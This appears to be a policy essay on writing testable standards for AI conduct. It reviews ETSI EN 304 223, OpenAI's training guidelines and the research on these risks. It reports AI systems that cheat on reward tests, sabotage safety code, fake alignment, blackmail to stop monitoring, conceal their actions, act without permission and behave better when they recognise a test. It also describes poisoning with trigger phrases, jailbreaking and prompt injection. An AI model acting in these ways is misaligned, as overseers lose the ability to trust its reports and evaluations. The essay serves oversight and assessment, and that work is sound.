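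ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a European standard also known as EN 304 223, applies to all AI systems that a company intends to deploy. Developers and operators must design these systems to withstand adversarial attacks, unexpected inputs and system failure. This provision comes closest to a robustness requirement, but it doesn't specify a range of inputs or a level of performance. The standard treats AI security as part of cybersecurity, so it is of little use when a model misleads its user without an attacker's involvement.

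ETSI's data requirements are more concrete. Developers must check and clean data as far as their access allows, and document where public data came from. They should also record the address of each web page and when they collected it. ETSI acknowledges that developers will probably discover poisoned data only after training, if at all. The records therefore don't prevent an attack, but they help a developer check whether a reported one reached its data.

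In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any RL run on a frontier model. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power will be hard.

OpenAI's guidelines recommend that both people and AI agents review training datasets, and that models be penalised for exploiting flaws in a task, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. Developers should also track whether models recognise that they are being tested, and set thresholds that block further progress. 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, published by the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes how a training run is approved. A colleague writes a dissent identifying possible weaknesses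 in the safety case, and any senior reviewer can veto the run. Training pauses automatically if nobody answers a priority alert in time. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning training, not deployment.

| Document | Status | Training data | Robustness | Who sets the pass level? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU Code, safety and security chapter | Voluntary way of meeting legal duties | Filtering is one possible safeguard | Safeguards must hold under adversarial pressure | The provider, subject to the AI Office |
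| ETSI, EN 304 223 | Standard | Check the data and document public sources | Systems must withstand attacks and unexpected inputs | The developer or operator |
| OpenAI's training guidelines | The company's own | Review datasets and repair flawed tasks | Test alignment, including in worst cases | OpenAI |

### Narrow training, broad misconduct

Training a language model on bad examples of one task can affect its behaviour on unrelated tasks, whereas a sign detector trained on bad examples of one sign will mostly get that sign wrong. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples whose answers contained undisclosed security flaws. On a selected set of questions unrelated to programming, about 20% of the fine-tuned model's answers were misaligned, including some saying that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no misaligned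 answers to these questions.

The effect disappeared when the researchers kept the insecure code but changed the requests so that the user asked for flawed examples for a class. This resembles the case of the network that learned position when it was supposed to tell stars from moons. The original 6,000 examples fit both a narrow rule (write insecure code) and a broad one (act like somebody who means the user harm), and nothing in the data ruled out the broad one. The classroom requests gave the insecure code an innocent explanation.

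Later studies looked for the cause inside the networks, using "feature" to mean a pattern of internal activity rather than a property of the input. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) identified patterns that resemble a character or persona. Strengthening or weakening them could increase or reduce the misconduct. According to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), researchers can find the relevant patterns before any harmful fine-tuning, which suggests that the fine-tuning strengthens something the model already has.

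In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), harmful fine-tuning led to misaligned answers between 16.67% and 35% of the time, depending on the model and the subject of the examples. Fine-tuning on good examples rarely did. Activity patterns associated with manipulation, sarcasm, role-play and evading restrictions became stronger in every model, while those associated with refusal, empathy and being an assistant became weaker. However, most of the patterns with the largest changes had no apparent connection with alignment, so an assessor couldn't simply set a limit on how much a network's activity may change.

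The misconduct also varies from question to question. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that a model's internal activity on test questions before fine-tuning could predict how aligned its answers would be afterwards. If this holds for larger models, developers could use it to choose which questions to test most heavily. A short list chosen without these predictions could easily miss the areas where the model behaves worst.

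### When models learn to cheat

No developer would deliberately train a product on insecure code, but many accidentally reward cheating. In a typical reinforcement learning task, the model writes a program and automatic tests score it. If the model finds a way to end the tests before they check anything, it gets full marks without solving the problem. This is called reward hacking, and training on that score makes the model more likely to do it again.

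In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model documents describing reward hacks, then trained it on real coding tasks that were vulnerable to them. As the model learned to cheat, it also began to cooperate with malicious users and pretend to be aligned. It tried to sabotage code for safety research in 12% of the trials designed to test this.

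Further safety training on ordinary chat prompts made the model behave well in chat tests, but it still misbehaved when it worked as an agent with tools. Testers should therefore report results for chats and agent tasks separately.

Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, reproduced the main result with the publicly downloadable model Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They took 103 programming problems, made the tests incorrect so that an honest solution would fail, and told the model about ways to cheat. The models that learned to cheat did so nearly 100% of the time by the end of training. Jose and Stastny scored misconduct by averaging ten measures, including whether the model would frame a colleague and whether it would blackmail someone to stop a monitoring system. Scores rose as models learned to cheat, but not in runs where the model never learned to.

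Closing the loopholes is therefore the most direct remedy, and a standard could require developers to search for them before training. Developers could also use inoculation prompting, which means leaving the loopholes in place and telling the model during training that exploiting them is acceptable. In MacDiarmid and colleagues' experiments, this cut the broader misconduct by 75% to 90%, although the model still cheated almost all the time. It also worked for Jose and Stastny, whose inoculated models scored about the same as models that had never cheated. But they report that another replication, by Golechha and colleagues (2026), found no measurable benefit on the models it tested. A standard that made the technique compulsory would rely on a result that doesn't yet hold across models.

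Jose and Stastny also tried to teach the model the same idea beforehand by training it on about 56,000 synthetic documents that described reward hacking as a useful way to find weaknesses. Afterwards the model described reward hacking favourably, defended this view when challenged and approved of its own cheating. By these measures the model had adopted the idea, so learning to cheat should have done little further damage.

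Instead, these models became more misaligned than models that had never read the documents. Their scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across four runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 across five runs without the documents. The reported p-value is 0.008, because only one of the 126 ways to divide nine runs into groups of four and five puts the four highest scores in the group of four. The experiment is small and uses one model, but it raises a serious concern for assessors. A test of what a model professes can give the intended result and still wrongly predict how the model will behave after more training. This matters because developers often train released models further.

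### Poisoned documents and hostile prompts

An attacker can also cause misconduct deliberately. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They added 100, 250 or 500 documents to the training data in which a trigger phrase was followed by gibberish. They counted the attack as successful if a model produced gibberish after the phrase and normal text otherwise.

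Attacks with 100 poisoned documents did not succeed, but 250 were enough for every size of model tested. The largest models were trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest, but this didn't protect them. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the poisoned documents made up only 0.00016% of the training tokens, so the data would have met a requirement to be 99.999% clean.

Random inspection wouldn't help much either. If the 260 billion tokens came in documents of 1,000 tokens each, about one document in a million would be poisoned. An inspector would have to read roughly three million to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Automatic filters can check every document, but their designers need to know what to look for.

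Producing gibberish is a fairly harmless fault, which Souly and colleagues chose partly because it is easy to measure. When they fine-tuned an existing model to comply with harmful requests after a trigger, the number of poisoned examples again mattered far more than their share of the data. Continued training on clean text slowly weakened another trigger, which switched the model's language, so later stages of training may give a commercial model some protection. That protection can't be relied on without testing, and testers can't easily find a trigger they don't know. The fine-tuned models, for example, still refused harmful requests when the trigger was missing or replaced by a similar phrase.

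Other attacks happen during use. People word requests to get round a model's restrictions, which is often called jailbreaking, or hide instructions in a web page or document that the model will read while doing something else. In adversarial training for images, engineers can limit attacks to a maximum change per colour value, ε, such as 8/255. Language has no obvious equivalent, because removing "not" from an instruction reverses it, while rewriting the whole sentence may leave its meaning the same. Developers therefore have to train and test on collections of attacks that someone has already thought of.

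Attackers can also keep trying. If each attempt independently has a one in a thousand chance of succeeding, an attacker who makes a thousand attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. A requirement should therefore state how many attempts the attacker gets.

### Models that recognise tests

Developers can train models directly for good conduct. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, taught the models o3 and o4-mini to reason about a short set of written principles before acting. One principle prohibited covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly on a test. In 26 kinds of test that differed from the training tasks, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini.

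The improvement carried over to unfamiliar situations, which is encouraging evidence of generalisation. But the models sometimes wrote in their reasoning that they were probably being tested, and did so more often after the training. Covert actions became more common when the researchers removed this suspicion from the reasoning, and rarer when they strengthened it. Part of the improvement may therefore depend on the models recognising that they are being tested.

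Signs that a situation is a test can act as a shortcut, in the sense used for image models, because they accompany good conduct during evaluation and are missing in use. Suppose a model takes covert actions in 0.4% of test cases overall, but recognises 90% of the cases as tests and always behaves well in those. All its covert actions then occur in the other 10%, at a rate of 4%. In real work that doesn't look like a test, users would see covert actions ten times as often as the overall figure suggests.

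Testers can report results separately for runs where the model recognises the test and runs where it doesn't, as they would for birds on matching and mismatched backgrounds. These labels will be less reliable, because a model may recognise a test without writing that it has. According to The Indian Express, OpenAI's training guidelines would keep the model's step-by-step reasoning hidden from automatic graders. Otherwise, training could teach the model to omit incriminating reasoning, and testers would lose their best evidence.

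Methods applied earlier in training also have limits. Jose and Stastny cite a 2026 study in which Korbak and colleagues trained models, between pretraining and fine-tuning, on documents about good conduct. The effects often didn't last through later training or carry over to more realistic tests.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

In 2026, OpenAI's conduct tests both missed failures and stopped a release. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes a model for long tasks that failed during limited internal use in ways the existing pre-deployment tests hadn't captured. The company suspended access, built new tests from those failures and added monitoring before restoring limited access.

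The same month, OpenAI's agents attacked the model-hosting company Hugging Face during a security evaluation. OpenAI then paused RL training for two weeks on models intended for deployment. It kept its largest planned run on hold while it gathered more evidence of alignment from smaller runs, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026).

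In September, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi quotes the Wall Street Journal's interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. Jain said the model was less honest than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, about which actions it had taken. It was also more likely to go ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe.

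The decision is good evidence that a developer can measure conduct well enough to act on the result at a commercial cost, but weaker evidence that the tests would satisfy an outside assessor. Jain compared the model with its predecessor and didn't set a minimum score. Such a comparison detects a decline, but if the old model concealed its actions in 2% of tasks, a new one that did so in 1.9% would pass.

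OpenAI also hopes to train new models from the same base. If it keeps training and retesting until a version passes, it will have the same problem as the team that picked the best of 20 candidates, and somebody will need to test that version on new scenarios.

By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reported that the company had introduced safety cases and required stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. During training, when OpenAI is less certain of a model's alignment, it relies more on isolating and monitoring the model.

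### Whether a standard could set a testable requirement

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, tie a safety case to a given context. A general-purpose model has no single context, but a product built on it often does. A company selling a coding agent can list the agent's tools and permissions, the kinds of task it accepts and how long it may work alone. The list is narrower than everything the model could do, and it can serve as an ODD. A requirement for such a product might read as follows, with invented figures:

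> In coding tasks that last up to eight hours and use only the listed tools, the agent shall not attempt a forbidden action or conceal an action from the user in more than 1 in 1,000 tasks. Independent testers shall demonstrate this with 95% confidence on scenarios the developer has not seen, counting only those in which the agent shows no sign of recognising that it is being tested.

Testers could check this by running 2,995 independent scenarios without a failure, or about 30,000 in total if the agent recognised nine out of ten as tests. Running one scenario 100 times would still count as one scenario, just as 58 frames of a stop sign count as one sign. The requirement includes failed attempts, because an action blocked by the sandbox is evidence about the sandbox, not the agent's restraint. thezvi similarly objects to OpenAI's guidelines, arguing that a prevented attempt should still count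 as an incident.

Some in the industry support common requirements. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) calls on OpenAI's behalf for mandatory national safety rules based on capability. OpenAI also argues, in a post quoted by BusinessToday's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*, that standards could settle what counts as high-quality evidence and how rigorous safeguards have to be. thezvi reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a standards body by early 2027. Such a body would still have to define acceptable conduct, because a capability threshold only determines which models need scrutiny.

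Misconduct is harder to define than a missed stop sign. In Jose and Stastny's broadest test, one language model both invented the scenarios and scored the results. This is a practical way to score thousands of long transcripts, but the model makes mistakes. If it wrongly flags 0.5% of good transcripts, 3,000 scenarios will produce about 15 false alarms, which people can review in a day or two. Misconduct that it misses is more dangerous, because nobody has a reason to read those transcripts. People should therefore read a random sample of the transcripts that passed, and the standard should specify the sample size.

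The stronger objection is that a fixed test may stop measuring what it was meant to measure. Developers will train on published scenarios, attackers will invent new prompts, and models may get better at recognising evaluations. Keeping scenarios secret and replacing them regularly reduces the first problem but makes it harder to compare results from year to year. A requirement is still useful for rejecting models, since a model that fails in 5% of unfamiliar scenarios is unfit for the coding product above. Meeting the requirement is much weaker evidence that a model is safe. In either case, the result applies only to the declared use.

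Passing the test convincingly would still not be enough for the most harmful actions. An agent service that handles a million tasks a day could meet the limit of 1 in 1,000 and still break its rules a thousand times a day. If one of those breaches could destroy a hospital's records, the operator needs a limit closer to those in aviation, and no feasible number of test scenarios could show that the model alone meets it. The operator can instead deny the system permission to delete the records. ETSI already requires developers and operators to grant a system only the permissions it needs on other systems, and an assessor can check this without predicting how the model will behave.
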